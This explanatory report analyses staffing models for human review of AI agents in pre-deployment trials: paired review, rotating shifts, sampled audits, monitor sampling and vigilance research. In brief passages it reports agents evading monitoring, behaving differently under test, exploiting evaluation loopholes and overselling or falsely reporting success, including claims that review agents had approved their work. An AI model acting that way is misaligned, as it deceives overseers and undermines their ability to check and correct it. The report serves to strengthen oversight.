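# Staffing human review of autonomous AI agents in pre-deployment trials

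## What reviewers do in an agent trial, and four ways to staff the work

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to choose and carry out actions on a computer. Before release, developers and prospective customers can try an agent on realistic or real tasks while reviewers check what it does. The reviewers may work alone, in pairs, in rotating shifts, or as auditors who look at only some of the work. These arrangements differ in cost and in what reviewers miss, and no published trial appears to compare all four on AI agents.

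Unlike a language model that explains an investment strategy, an agent can place the trades, in an example from *How are AI agents used?* (2026). *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, sets four conditions for an autonomous one: it keeps its state from one interaction to the next, plans several steps towards a user's goal, calls outside tools and services, and can act without a person approving each step. The last condition makes review hard. *How are AI agents used?* points out that autonomy depends on how people configure the system, so the organisers of a trial can make the same agent ask for approval before every step or before none.

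In a pre-deployment trial, an agent does real or realistic tasks under observation before anyone decides whether to release it. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) describes stages of exposure for software that agents help to write, and these also suit agents themselves: replay and simulation, then shadow use (the system receives a copy of live traffic but cannot affect users), then a small group of users, then gradual release. A pre-deployment trial covers the first two stages and sometimes a small pilot on real accounts. Outsiders can see little of how companies staff this work. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found no published internal safety results for 25 of the 30 deployed agents it examined.

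A run is one attempt by the agent at one task, from instruction to finish, and the transcript is its written record. (*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic, uses "trial" for a single attempt; here the word always means the whole period.) The transcript holds the agent's outputs, tool calls, written reasoning and intermediate results, but it does not prove what happened. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent says at the end of the transcript that it has booked the flight, but the real test is whether the database contains a reservation.

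Automated tests are good at catching failures that someone foresaw. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) explains that they cannot catch the others because developers build agents to work flexibly without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list every sequence of actions or every failure beforehand. Behaviour also varies from run to run, and an early mistake can affect later steps. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds in 75% of runs will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

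Models may behave differently under test, too. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that models now more often distinguish test settings from real deployment and exploit loopholes in evaluations. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) cites incidents in which agents that had looked capable in internal assessments failed in deployment. Scores can also understate what an agent can do. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reads transcripts alongside pass rates partly because software bugs can stop an agent from finishing a task it could otherwise complete. Human reviewers look for problems that the tests weren't written to catch.

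### Approving, watching and reading

Reviewers in a trial do up to three jobs, which differ mainly in what a person can still prevent.

In approval, the agent stops before an action and waits for a reviewer's decision. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a sequence in which the agent pauses, the reviewer is shown the context, the decision is recorded, and the agent then resumes. Only approval can reliably prevent an irreversible act such as a payment. But the reviewer sees only what the software submits, and can miss a harmful plan whose steps each look fine. Waiting also slows the run. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes reducing the delay by suspending only the steps that depend on the held action.

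Having the agent ask reviewers to confirm every action does not solve the problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity both told a US government consultation that people who get used to confirmation prompts start approving without scrutiny.

In live monitoring, the reviewer watches a run as it happens and can stop it, which prevents further steps but does not undo those already taken. This suits errors that build up over several steps. It does little against a single fast command. If an agent wipes a database in one second, a reviewer who takes ten seconds to react is too late to stop it.

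In transcript review, someone reads the record after the run ends. This is too late to prevent anything in that run, although staff may still be able to reverse some of its effects. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes consulting a person after an irreversible action as "notification rather than control". Late review would be a serious weakness after release, but it matters less before release because the finding can still delay the launch or lead to a fix before the next run. It does almost no harm if the agent worked in a sealed test environment with invented customers, but it may do a great deal if the agent held a real company's credentials.

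Many trials will need a mixture. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) advises organisations to log every run and to sort the agent's decisions by whether they need review before execution, after execution, or not at all.

### What the work does to the reviewer

All three jobs depend on the reviewer paying attention, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that the work itself wears attention down. In their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from what Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation: the more a machine does, the less its operator practises and knows about the current situation, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails. Agents add to the problem because their records are long and arrive faster than anyone can read them, and their own accounts of what they did can be misleading.

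Developers often use human approval to train and judge their systems. A tired reviewer approves fluent, confident summaries, and if developers count those approvals as successes, training will favour agents that write such summaries.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to several objections. One is that people learned to live with search engines and might adapt to agents too. They reply that a search engine returns results for a user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise partway through a plan. They agree that better displays and logs would help, but say no display removes the fatigue of a long session of approvals. Another objection is that well-aligned agents will need no overseer. They answer that nobody has demonstrated such agents, and that training on human ratings depends on the same fatigued judgement.

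This position paper collects other people's findings and runs no experiment of its own. Much of its evidence concerns people who oversee an AI system while using it for their own work. A reviewer hired for a four-week trial has little time to lose professional skill, but the findings on fatigue and habitual approval apply much more directly. The remedies also apply, and several are staffing decisions: shifts, rotation between tasks, enforced breaks, a second check on consequential actions, and audits. According to the paper, rotations, breaks and audits work even when the reviewer's judgement is failing. The paper does not rank the remedies or estimate their costs.

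### Four staffing models

| Model | Who checks a given run | What the organisers must settle |
|---|---|---|
| Single monitor | One person, who alone is responsible for it | How many runs that person takes on |
| Paired review | Two people, at the same time or one after the other | Whether the second person sees the first one's findings |
| Rotating shifts | Whoever is on duty, as reviewers take turns at the same post | The limit on time at work, and the handover |
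| Sampled audit | A reviewer, usually afterwards, if the run is in the sample; otherwise nobody | The size of the sample, and whether chance or risk selects it |

In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) calls checking by two people parallel if they work simultaneously and sequential if one follows the other. A paired review is blinded if the second person does not see what the first one found. Cymek also warns that two people who share a check are rarely independent. The benefit of paying a second reviewer depends largely on dependence, the degree to which that reviewer tends to miss the same problems as the first.

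The four models can be combined because they cover different parts of a staffing plan. Single monitoring and pairing concern how many people review a run, shifts concern how long anyone works without relief, and audits concern how many runs are reviewed at all. Two people can watch together and hand over to another two every hour, or one person can watch every run live while a colleague reads one transcript in twenty. Comparing pairs with shifts therefore means little unless the two plans are otherwise the same.

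Not every staffing model fits every job. Sampling works well for reviewing transcripts but poorly for approvals, because a payment outside the sample goes through without anyone approving it. Shifts matter most in live monitoring, where the reviewer cannot take even a ten-minute break.

### How to tell whether a model works

Detection rate is the share of real problems in the reviewed material that the reviewers catch. An auditor who reads a tenth of the runs can therefore have an excellent detection rate even if most of the trial's problems are in transcripts nobody read. A false alarm is a flag on something that was not a problem, and somebody has to spend time clearing it. Time to detection runs from the agent's action to the reviewer's flag. Cost is measured in reviewer hours, including second readings and handovers.

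Fatigue appears as a vigilance decrement, a fall in detection the longer a person watches for rare events. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays level, and planting known errors to see whether the reviewer catches them. Planted errors also help estimate the detection rate, which is hard to do otherwise because nobody knows how many problems there were in a real trial.

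The last yardstick is diffusion of responsibility, the weakening of each person's sense of duty to act when others share the task. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, put students in separate rooms for a discussion over an intercom, then played a recording of a participant apparently having a seizure. Of the students who thought they alone could hear it, 85% reported it before the voice cut out, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were. Many of those who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands, and the experimenters judged them to be still undecided rather than indifferent. The groups were small, at 13, 26 and 13 people, but the results are relevant to pairs of reviewers because, by one calculation, the victim was about as likely to get help from one bystander as from two.

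Social loafing is a different failure, in which a person puts less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. *Many Hands Make Light the Work* (Latané, Williams and Harkins, 1979) measured the noise students made when clapping and shouting. Pairs made 71% as much noise as their members made alone, added together, and groups of six made 40%. Poor coordination caused some of that loss, so in a second experiment students shouted alone while believing that others were shouting too. They still put in considerably less effort than when they thought they were shouting alone.

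In agent review, loafing means skimming a transcript because a colleague will read it as well. Diffusion of responsibility can affect even a reviewer who read every line, saw a strange command, and left it to the colleague to raise. Reading times can expose loafing, but not a problem that someone noticed and nobody reported. The wider literature separates the two less clearly. *Social Agency as a continuum*, for instance, treats loafing as one effect of diffused responsibility. Separating them helps with staffing because the obvious remedy for loafing is to record each person's work, while the obvious remedy for diffusion is to give a named person the duty to stop the run.

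### An invented trial for the arithmetic

Suppose a company tries an agent for four weeks and collects 1,000 runs. In 10 of them the agent takes a serious out-of-scope action, meaning something consequential that its task did not authorise. A reviewer needs 15 minutes per run and catches 70% of such actions. These figures are hypothetical, chosen to keep the sums easy.

Some of these figures are easier to defend than others. The volume is modest compared with a dataset from METR (2025), a research group that tests AI models, which has 10,919 agent transcripts, of which reviewers read 2,690 by hand. A rate of ten bad runs in 1,000 is also plausible. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe evasion of monitoring and severe misrepresentation of success, each in around 2% of sessions. Those are different behaviours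 from a different setting, so they support only the order of magnitude.

The 15-minute reading time and the 70% detection rate are less certain. A run that lasted hours could take far longer to read, and most readers might miss a subtle action in a long record. A fixed 70% also leaves out fatigue, which is the main reason for having shifts. Even at 15 minutes per run, reading every run once takes 250 hours, more than a full-time employee works in four weeks.

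### Evidence from other fields, and where it fits badly

Research on people who review agents is new, but radiologists, baggage screeners, pilots and clinical trial monitors have watched for rare problems for decades. Some of these problems are about as rare as the failures in the invented trial. Cymek reports 3 to 5 cancers per 1,000 breast screening cases. The case for applying research on these jobs to agent review is that people's attention flags, and sharing a duty affects them, whatever they are watching. The size of these effects may still depend on the material, and agents differ from X-rays in important ways.

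Agents act fast, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) questions whether people can oversee them effectively at superhuman speed and scale, particularly where agents and their subagents interact. A radiologist reads one case at a time, but test software can start many agent runs at once, so a reviewer monitoring them live has to choose which one to watch. Detection rates from single-screen experiments may overstate how many problems that reviewer would catch.

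The records are long, and the evidence of a problem may be one tool call among hundreds or a mismatch between two entries far apart. Results from tasks where reviewers can see the whole item at a glance are little help in predicting how many such mismatches a reviewer will find.

Finally, unlike a suitcase, an agent writes a summary of its own work, which can mislead reviewers. Transluce counts overconfident, misleading or false statements in these summaries as "overselling success"; in some severe cases, the agent falsely claimed that review agents had approved its work. This especially matters for pairs of reviewers, because both may believe the same confident summary. The second reviewer would then add less than a second radiologist adds to an X-ray.

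## Calculating what reviewers, samples and rosters can deliver

Suppose each reviewer catches a share p of the problems, and one reviewer's misses have no bearing on another's. One person misses a share 1 − p, two people both miss (1 − p)², and n people between them catch

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each reviewer catches 70% of problems, two together catch 91% and three catch 97.3%, the same figures Cymek uses to introduce the idea. The invented trial has ten serious out-of-scope actions, so one reviewer would catch 7, two would catch 9.1 and three would catch about 9.7. Each reviewer needs 250 hours, so the second adds 2.1 catches for 250 more hours, and the third adds about 0.6 for another 250.

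Engineers have multiplied failure rates like this since the 1950s. Downer (2009) explains in *When Failure is an Option* that the method appeals to engineers because it gives them figures they don't need a laboratory test to reach. If two components each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing over some period, the chance that both fail is 1 in 100 million. But this holds only if no single event can disable both. In June 1982 a cloud of volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 over the Indian Ocean. The industry had thought losing all four so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault.

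### When reviewers miss the same things

Reviewers who work carefully and independently can still miss the same problems, because some problems are harder to see. Suppose five of the ten serious actions are blatant and each reviewer has a 95% chance of catching them, while the other five are subtle and the chance is 45%. The average is still 70%. Two reviewers will together catch nearly all the blatant actions but only about 70% of the subtle ones, or 85% overall, instead of the 91% expected if all ten were equally hard to catch.

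The standard correction for this comes from Swain and Guttmann's (1980) *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, which estimates how much one failure raises the chance of the next, including when one person checks another's work. If the two people were independent and equally good, the chance of an error getting past both would be the square of one person's error rate, a situation Swain and Guttmann call "most unusual". They set five levels of dependence, each with an equation for the chance that the second person fails given that the first has failed. In the table, k is the share of problems a reviewer would miss alone, here 30%.

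| Dependence | Chance that the second reviewer misses what the first missed | With k = 30% | Share the pair catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 30% | 91% |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 33.5% | 90% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 40% | 88% |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 65% | 80.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 70% |

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, combine the five equations of THERP, the handbook's method, into one. If the first person fails, the second person's chance of failing is a + (1 − a)k, where k is the chance of failing when working alone and a is the degree of dependence (0%, 5%, 14.3%, 50% or 100%). Using a pair instead of a single reviewer therefore lowers the chance of a miss by (1 − a) × k × (1 − k). With k at 30%, the reduction is 21 percentage points for an independent pair and half that at high dependence. For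 two equally good reviewers, a is also the correlation between their misses. In the example of blatant and subtle actions, that correlation is about 30%.

The 50% figure does not deserve much trust. Swain and Guttmann chose their values to give believable answers for power plants. They rejected an evenly spaced scale because its jump from zero to low dependence was too big. According to Yang and Park, the values had no documented technical basis, but analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades.

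Their own estimates of dependence, from students starting up a simulated reactor, range from about 20% to 100% across eight pairs of steps. Each estimate rests on 12 to 16 attempts and only one or two cases in which both steps failed. They also assume that a student would fail a step once in a thousand times without an earlier failure, although students failed the earlier step of each pair in 6% to 33% of attempts. If the true rate is higher, dependence is lower than they estimate. They measured one person's successive actions, so the results apply only loosely to a second reader. High dependence is a reasonable, cautious assumption for planning. With *a* at 20%, the pair in the invented trial would catch 87%.

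Dependence between reviewers' misses raises the joint miss rate proportionally more when the reviewers are good. If each misses only 1% of problems, squaring that rate gives one joint miss in 10,000, but high dependence gives about one in 200. If each misses 30%, high dependence only roughly doubles the joint misses. A very low joint miss rate for two excellent reviewers therefore deserves more suspicion than a moderate rate for two average ones.

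Swain and Guttmann's advice on judging the level of dependence is more useful than their percentages. Dependence rises when people have similar training, status and responsibilities, and when two tasks are close together in time or place. In their example of a tax return, someone who checks a sum by adding the column from the top again will probably repeat the error. Adding from the bottom helps, and starting afresh the next day makes the second attempt at the arithmetic almost independent. But someone who misreads an ambiguous instruction on the form will probably misread it again, however long they wait.

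Two people reviewing an agent with the same vague definition of "out of scope" have the same difficulty, even if they work separately. They need a clearer definition or a second reader from a different job. In a worse case from the same example, an accountant relies on a client's believable but false list of expenses and has no chance of catching the error. A reviewer who reads only the agent's summary is in that position. Having the second reader start with the tool calls should make the two reviews less dependent on each other, with little extra work.

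### How far each person can slip

Social loafing can also lower each reviewer's own detection rate. Two independent reviewers do no better than one who detects 70% of problems if they both miss the same problem 30% of the time. This happens when each misses about 55% of problems (the square root of 0.3 is about 0.55), so each reviewer's detection rate can fall to about 45% before the second reviewer adds nothing. When their misses are highly dependent, the break-even rate is 58%, which leaves much less room for decline.

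### Either may flag, or both must agree

All these figures assume that a problem counts as caught if either reviewer flags it. If both must flag it, two independent reviewers who each catch 70% of problems will together catch 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, which is less than one reviewer would catch alone.

The stricter rule produces far fewer false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly flags 5% of the 990 harmless runs, one person raises about 50 false alarms. An independent pair raises about 97 if either may flag a run, and two or three if both must agree. If each false alarm takes half an hour to clear, letting either person flag adds about 24 hours of work, on top of the 250 hours for the second reading. Cymek cites a study of mammogram reading in which the extra false alarms outweighed the extra cancers found.

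The more dependent the two reviewers' judgments are, the closer the catch rates under the two rules. At high dependence, the pair catches about 80% if either may flag and 60% if both must agree. The two rates always add up to twice the rate for one reviewer.

A trial can use both rules for different decisions. Either reviewer should be able to pause a run, because a needless pause wastes only minutes. Requiring both to agree makes more sense before a finding counts as a reason to delay release. Someone then has to settle disagreements, which creates another weak point. Downer notes that backup systems need a further mechanism to decide which component has failed, and that engineers cannot keep adding backups for that mechanism. If the trial lead routinely sides with the reviewer who saw nothing, a flag will in practice count only when both reviewers agree.

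### Sagan's argument that more people can mean less safety

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States moved quickly to add guards at its nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that extra guards could increase the risk they were there to reduce. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, summarises his reasons: one event can defeat all the supposedly separate safeguards, people shirk (Sagan's word for social loafing), and people who feel safer take more risks, which Sagan calls overcompensation.

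The common cause of failure Sagan had in mind for guards was the insider, since each new recruit might be working for the attackers. In agent trials, adding people can backfire even when all of them are loyal. If two people share an approval queue and an agent can resubmit a refused request to whichever of them is free, a harmful action fails only if both would refuse it. The pair then blocks 49% of such actions, whereas a lone approver who stuck to the first refusal would block 70%. The simple fix is to make any refusal final unless someone senior reverses it.

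*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) gives the numbers from Sagan's simple model of shirking. One guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. Bunn thought it more plausible that each extra guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85. The table applies both versions to reviewers who are 70% effective when working alone and whose misses are otherwise independent.

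| Reviewers per run | No shirking | Each addition subtracts 15 points | Each addition multiplies by 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 91% | 80% | 84% |
| 3 | 97% | 78% | 88% |
| 4 | 99% | 68% | 89% |
| 5 | over 99% | 41% | 90% |

Even under Sagan's harsh assumption, a second reviewer helps, but a third doesn't, and a fourth makes the team slightly worse than one person. In Bunn's version, the team's performance never collapses, but reviewers after the third add almost nothing. Bunn mainly complained that nobody had published data on how strong these effects are, and said mock attacks could provide some. Planted errors could provide similar data for reviewers. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, by Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, provides laboratory evidence of shirking. In their experiment, people who shared a monitoring task checked less than people who worked alone.

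Shirking and dependence are more worrying together than alone. Two reviewers whose catch rates have each dropped to 55%, and whose misses are highly dependent, together catch 67%. That is slightly less than one reviewer at 70%, for twice the money. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, found a similar interaction in a simulation of guard forces. Common-cause failures made security fall as guards were added, while shirking wasted effort and aggravated the common-cause problem. Overcompensation did not backfire on its own, but it left the system with little margin when a common-cause failure came. The simulation only works out the consequences of Sagan's assumptions, so it isn't evidence that real guards behave this way.

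In the invented trial, a single reader misses 3 of the 10 serious actions, and a highly dependent pair misses about 2. Suppose the second reader reassures the organisers, and they give the agent riskier work. If the number of serious actions rises above about 15, the organisers have overcompensated, because the pair will miss more of them than the single reader did. This might be worthwhile in a sealed test environment, because the trial also uncovers more problems, but it isn't with real customers' accounts.

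Norman cites NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down, even though more than 100 people had taken part in its reviews. Norman suspects that fewer reviewers would have had a better chance of catching the error. That may be true, but one failure can't show it, because nobody knows what the same reviewers caught on other occasions.

Sagan's model also leaves out some effects. Bunn expects a hurried increase in staff to bring longer hours, less training and weaker vetting. On the other hand, guards who think they are hopelessly outnumbered may run away, and having more colleagues would make them more likely to stay and fight. Similarly, a junior reviewer who suspects a problem but doesn't want to halt an expensive trial alone might be more willing to do so with a colleague. Together, the numbers are a good reason to avoid large review teams,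 but a much weaker reason to avoid adding a second reviewer.

### What a sample can find

An auditor who reads a randomly chosen fraction f of the runs, and catches a share p of the problems in them, has a chance of f × p of catching any particular bad run. With B bad runs in the trial, the chance of catching at least one is approximately

1 − (1 − fp)ᴮ

Reading 100 of the 1,000 runs takes 25 hours. Each of the ten bad runs has a 7% chance of being both sampled and noticed, so the auditor has about a 52% chance of catching at least one, and catches 0.7 bad runs on average. About a third of such samples contain no bad runs, so even a more skilled auditor would find none in them. For a 95% chance of catching at least one, the auditor must read about 370 runs, which takes 92 hours.

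If the auditor finds nothing in n runs, the organisers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. If the true rate is r, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when r is roughly 3/n and is lower still for higher rates. A hundred clean runs therefore rule out rates above about 3% at that confidence level.

But the rule holds only if the auditor notices every problem. If the auditor catches 70% of them, the limit rises to about 4.3%, or 43 bad runs in 1,000, although the invented trial has only 10. To rule out a rate above 1%, the auditor would need to read about 430 runs and find no problems. Ruling out a rate above one in a thousand would take about 4,300, so even reading every run in the trial would not be enough. These limits apply to future use only if customers give the agent tasks similar to those in the trial.

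Sampling works much better for measuring common problems. If an agent skips a required check in 20% of its runs, an estimate from a sample of 100 will usually fall between 12% and 28%, as long as the auditor recognises every case. The precision depends almost entirely on how many runs the auditor reads, so 100 transcripts are about as informative for a trial of 100,000 runs as for a trial of 1,000.

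How many individual harms reviewers can stop depends on the fraction of transcripts they read. Reading a hundred transcripts catches 7% of the bad runs in the small trial and 0.07% in the large one. An auditor can therefore give a sound estimate of how often an agent misbehaves while missing almost every victim.

An automated monitor can choose a better sample for finding problems than random selection. If it flags 10% of 1,000 runs and its sensitivity (the share of bad runs it flags) is 80%, the 100 flagged runs include 8 of the 10 bad ones. A reviewer who reads them in 25 hours and detects the usual 70% of bad runs catches 5.6 on average, eight times as many as in a random sample of the same size.

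The 80% sensitivity is an assumption, and the expected number of catches is proportional to it. A monitor with 30% sensitivity would give 2.1 catches. One with 10% sensitivity would be no better than chance, because it would flag bad runs no more often than other runs.

The flagged runs also can't be used to estimate the overall rate of bad runs unless someone corrects for how the monitor chose them. Eight of the 100 flagged runs are bad, which suggests a rate of 8% when the real rate is 1%. The auditor also can't learn from them about the two bad runs the monitor missed. Adding 50 random runs from the unflagged 900 takes 12.5 hours and provides a weak check on the monitor. Even if all 50 look clean, up to about 9% of the unflagged runs could still be bad. If the monitor had missed all ten bad runs, reviewers would still find none of them in this sample about two times in three.

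### How many people a post needs

A week has 168 hours. Someone on a 40-hour contract who spends about six and a half weeks a year on holiday, sick leave and training works an average of 35 hours a week. Covering one post around the clock therefore takes 168 / 35 = 4.8 people, or five in practice. A post that always needs two people takes ten.

A roster of five reviewers has little slack and fails if one resigns. Eight-hour shifts mean 21 handovers a week, and a 15-minute overlap at each adds just over five hours, bringing the total to about 173 of the 175 hours the five can work. Short turns at the screen can require far more staff time. A rule of half an hour on and half an hour off doubles the number of people on each shift, unless those who are off can do other useful work, such as reading transcripts.

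Unlike power station operators, a team testing an agent before release can save money by stopping it when everyone goes home. Covering 40 hours a week takes little more than one person. Round-the-clock staffing makes sense if the tasks run overnight or the launch date leaves no time for pauses.

How many agents can the person at the post watch? Researchers who study robots call this number fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from two quantities. Neglect tolerance (NT) is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction effort (IE) is, roughly, the time a person must spend on it before turning away again. Then

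fan-out = (IE + NT) / IE

Suppose each run in the invented trial lasts two hours and needs 15 minutes of a reviewer's attention. The agent can go unwatched for the other 105 minutes, so the fan-out is 120 / 15 = 8. At that rate, one person can cover all 1,000 runs in 250 hours, compared with 2,000 hours if they watched the runs one at a time.

In practice people manage fewer. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, had groups of eight people race to search mazes with simulated robots for cash prizes. Each person had 18 robots. Average fan-out, the number of robots a person kept going at once, was 1.5 when the robots stopped at every obstacle, 2.9 when they could bounce off obstacles, and 5.1 when they could plan a way round. With fewer obstacles, fan-out for the planning robots rose from 5.1 to 9.1. A smaller display, which forced people to scroll, cut it from 5.1 to 4.0. Faster robots needed attention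 sooner. Tripling the speed of the simplest type reduced fan-out from 2.5 to 0.9, so people could not keep even one fully occupied.

Interaction effort grows with the number of robots, because the person must decide which one needs help and recall what it was doing before solving anything. Olsen and Wood also found that people often stepped in before a robot was stuck, because they saw trouble coming or did not trust it. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) separates how long a robot can cope alone from how long its operator thinks it can, and reports that the two most common older models overestimate fan-out.

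The formula also leaves no slack. At a fan-out of eight, eight agents occupy the reviewer completely, so if two need help in the same minute, one waits. A more basic problem for live monitoring is that Olsen and Goodrich define neglect tolerance by the robot's task performance, and an agent can perform its task well while deleting the wrong files. For preventing harm, the relevant time is how long the agent needs to do something irreversible, which may be a second. The fan-out is then close to one, unless the software holds dangerous actions until somebody approves them.

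### The cost of each problem caught

The table compares the four staffing models on the same invented trial. It assumes that the detection rate is 70% except where shirking lowers it, and that either member of a pair may flag. Dependence is high where stated. The hours exclude clearing false alarms and building the automated monitor. For shifts, reviewers change every two hours, and each handover occupies two people for five minutes.

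| Plan | Reviewer hours | Expected catches out of 10 | Hours per catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single monitor on every run | 250 | 7.0 | 36 |
| Paired review, independent | 500 | 9.1 | 55 |
| Paired review, high dependence | 500 | 8.1 | 62 |
| Paired review, high dependence, each member down to 55% | 500 | 6.7 | 74 |
| Rotating shifts on every run | 271 | 7.0 | 39 |
| Audit of 100 random runs | 25 | 0.7 | 36 |
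| Audit of the 100 runs flagged by the automated monitor | 25 | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| Single monitor on every run, second reader on the 100 flagged runs, high dependence | 275 | 7.8 | 35 |

The table assumes a 70% detection rate regardless of hours worked, which is the only reason rotating shifts appear wasteful. If fatigue would lower a single monitor's average below about 65%, rotating shifts would be worth the handovers.

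For pairs, the average time per catch understates the time each additional catch takes. At high dependence, a second reading of everything takes 250 hours and catches about one more serious action, or 238 hours per extra catch. At an assumed $100 an hour, that is $23,800, a low price for catching an action that would have emptied a customer's account but a high one for catching an action in a sandbox. If the second reader sees only the flagged runs, each extra catch takes about 30 hours, provided that problems in those runs are no easier for the first reader to spot than problems in the others.

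## Laboratory experiments on one person watching for rare failures

The cost estimates assumed that a reviewer catches 70% of problems, regardless of how long the session lasts or how rare the problems are. Laboratory experiments contradict both parts of that assumption. Research on long watches began in the Second World War, when British radar operators flying over the Bay of Biscay missed more and more submarines as their patrols went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

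In Mackworth's clock test, published in 1948, people watched a pointer move round a plain white dial, one step per second, and reported when it skipped a step. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev) gives the rate as 12 skips in 20 minutes. That is about 1 movement in 100, the same as the proportion of serious actions in the invented trial.

*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Academies, reports that detection fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly for the rest of a two-hour session. In later experiments the decline was usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15 minutes. A reviewer's third hour is therefore somewhat less of a concern than the first, when most of the loss occurs.

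How far detection falls over time depends on the task. It falls further when more harmless events go by each minute, even if the proportion of real signals stays the same. This is a concern for people reviewing agents that produce a stream of routine tool calls. Experiments on watching several sources at once have had conflicting results. In one with three displays, detection began to fall almost immediately. In others, people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed many signals throughout. A steady detection rate can therefore mean that someone was missing signals from the start.

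### Exhausted, bored or reluctant

A person who reports fewer signals may have become worse at telling them from harmless events (a loss of sensitivity) or may want more evidence before reporting one (a stricter criterion). See and colleagues (1995) pooled 42 studies with 138 experimental conditions and found that sensitivity usually fell. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) gives the average effect size as 0.71. This is the drop from the first to the last part of a session, divided by the unexplained variation in scores. The larger groups of conditions averaged between 0.38 and 0.74.

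Thomson and colleagues later argued that much of this loss could be an illusion. People raise almost no false alarms in many of these tasks, so when they become more cautious, only their correct detections can fall, and the standard formula treats this as lost sensitivity. They had people pick out the names of four-legged animals from a stream of words. For one group, they mixed in the names of other creatures as lures, which produced enough false alarms to measure. When they compared only the responses to targets and lures, they found that people had become more cautious but no less sensitive.

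Klein and Feltmate think lost sensitivity shouldn't be dismissed altogether, but they agree that a false-alarm rate near zero can make sensitivity seem to fall when it hasn't. Lapses, when the person isn't paying attention at all, can do the same. The distinction matters in a trial because a reviewer who has stopped noticing strange commands needs a rest, while one who notices them but hesitates to flag them may only need to hear that a needless pause does little harm.

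Psychologists also disagree about why attention declines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes two older kinds of theory. Overload theories hold that watching is hard work that uses up a limited supply of attention, which fits the finding that detection falls further on more demanding tasks and after lost sleep. Underload theories hold that watching is so dull that the mind drifts, which fits the finding that people sometimes do better when the task is more varied or when they have a second task.

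Newer theories combine the two. In one, people keep the same mental resources but gradually lose the control needed to keep those resources on the task. In one experiment, performance declined markedly under low and high mental load but not under moderate load, though that result has not always replicated. Nobody can yet calculate how much work would keep someone reviewing AI agents at a moderate load.

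### Breaks and changes of task

Mackworth found that a half-hour break after the first half hour fully restored performance. A telephone message urging people to try harder sharply improved their performance when it came an hour into the session, although waiting for the call had made them worse overall. Telling people beforehand that the second hour would include a danger zone with more signals had no effect, which suggests that a stern briefing may not keep reviewers alert during a trial.

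Much shorter interruptions can help too. In an early experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline in people watching a clock and responding to lights. In the invented trial, pauses at that rate would lengthen 250 hours of monitoring by about 25 hours.

The evidence on switching tasks is weaker. Ariga and Lleras (2011) reported that two brief switches to a memory task prevented a decline in performance on a long visual task. Helton and Russell (2012), in *Brief mental breaks and content-free cues may not keep you focused*, did not find this benefit. Rest seems to restore detection more reliably than a change of task, perhaps because the second task draws on the same kind of attention. Moving a tired reviewer from live monitoring to reading transcripts may be a poor substitute for a break.

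These results also count against the two-hour shifts in the cost table, since each reviewer would go through nearly the whole decline before being relieved. Half-hour turns would avoid more of the decline, but at ten minutes of staff time per handover they would raise the total from 271 hours to about 333. Even if they kept detection at 70%, they would take fewer hours per catch only if two-hour shifts averaged below about 57%, and a 10% decline from 70% would not bring detection that low. Pausing the agent while the same person rests takes less staff time, and someone reading transcripts can rest without pausing the agent.

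### When problems are rare

Most vigilance tasks use signals that vanish within moments, but a screening image stays visible until the reader moves on, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes. Live monitoring therefore resembles the clock test, while reading transcripts is closer to a visual search, such as looking for a gun in a suitcase X-ray.

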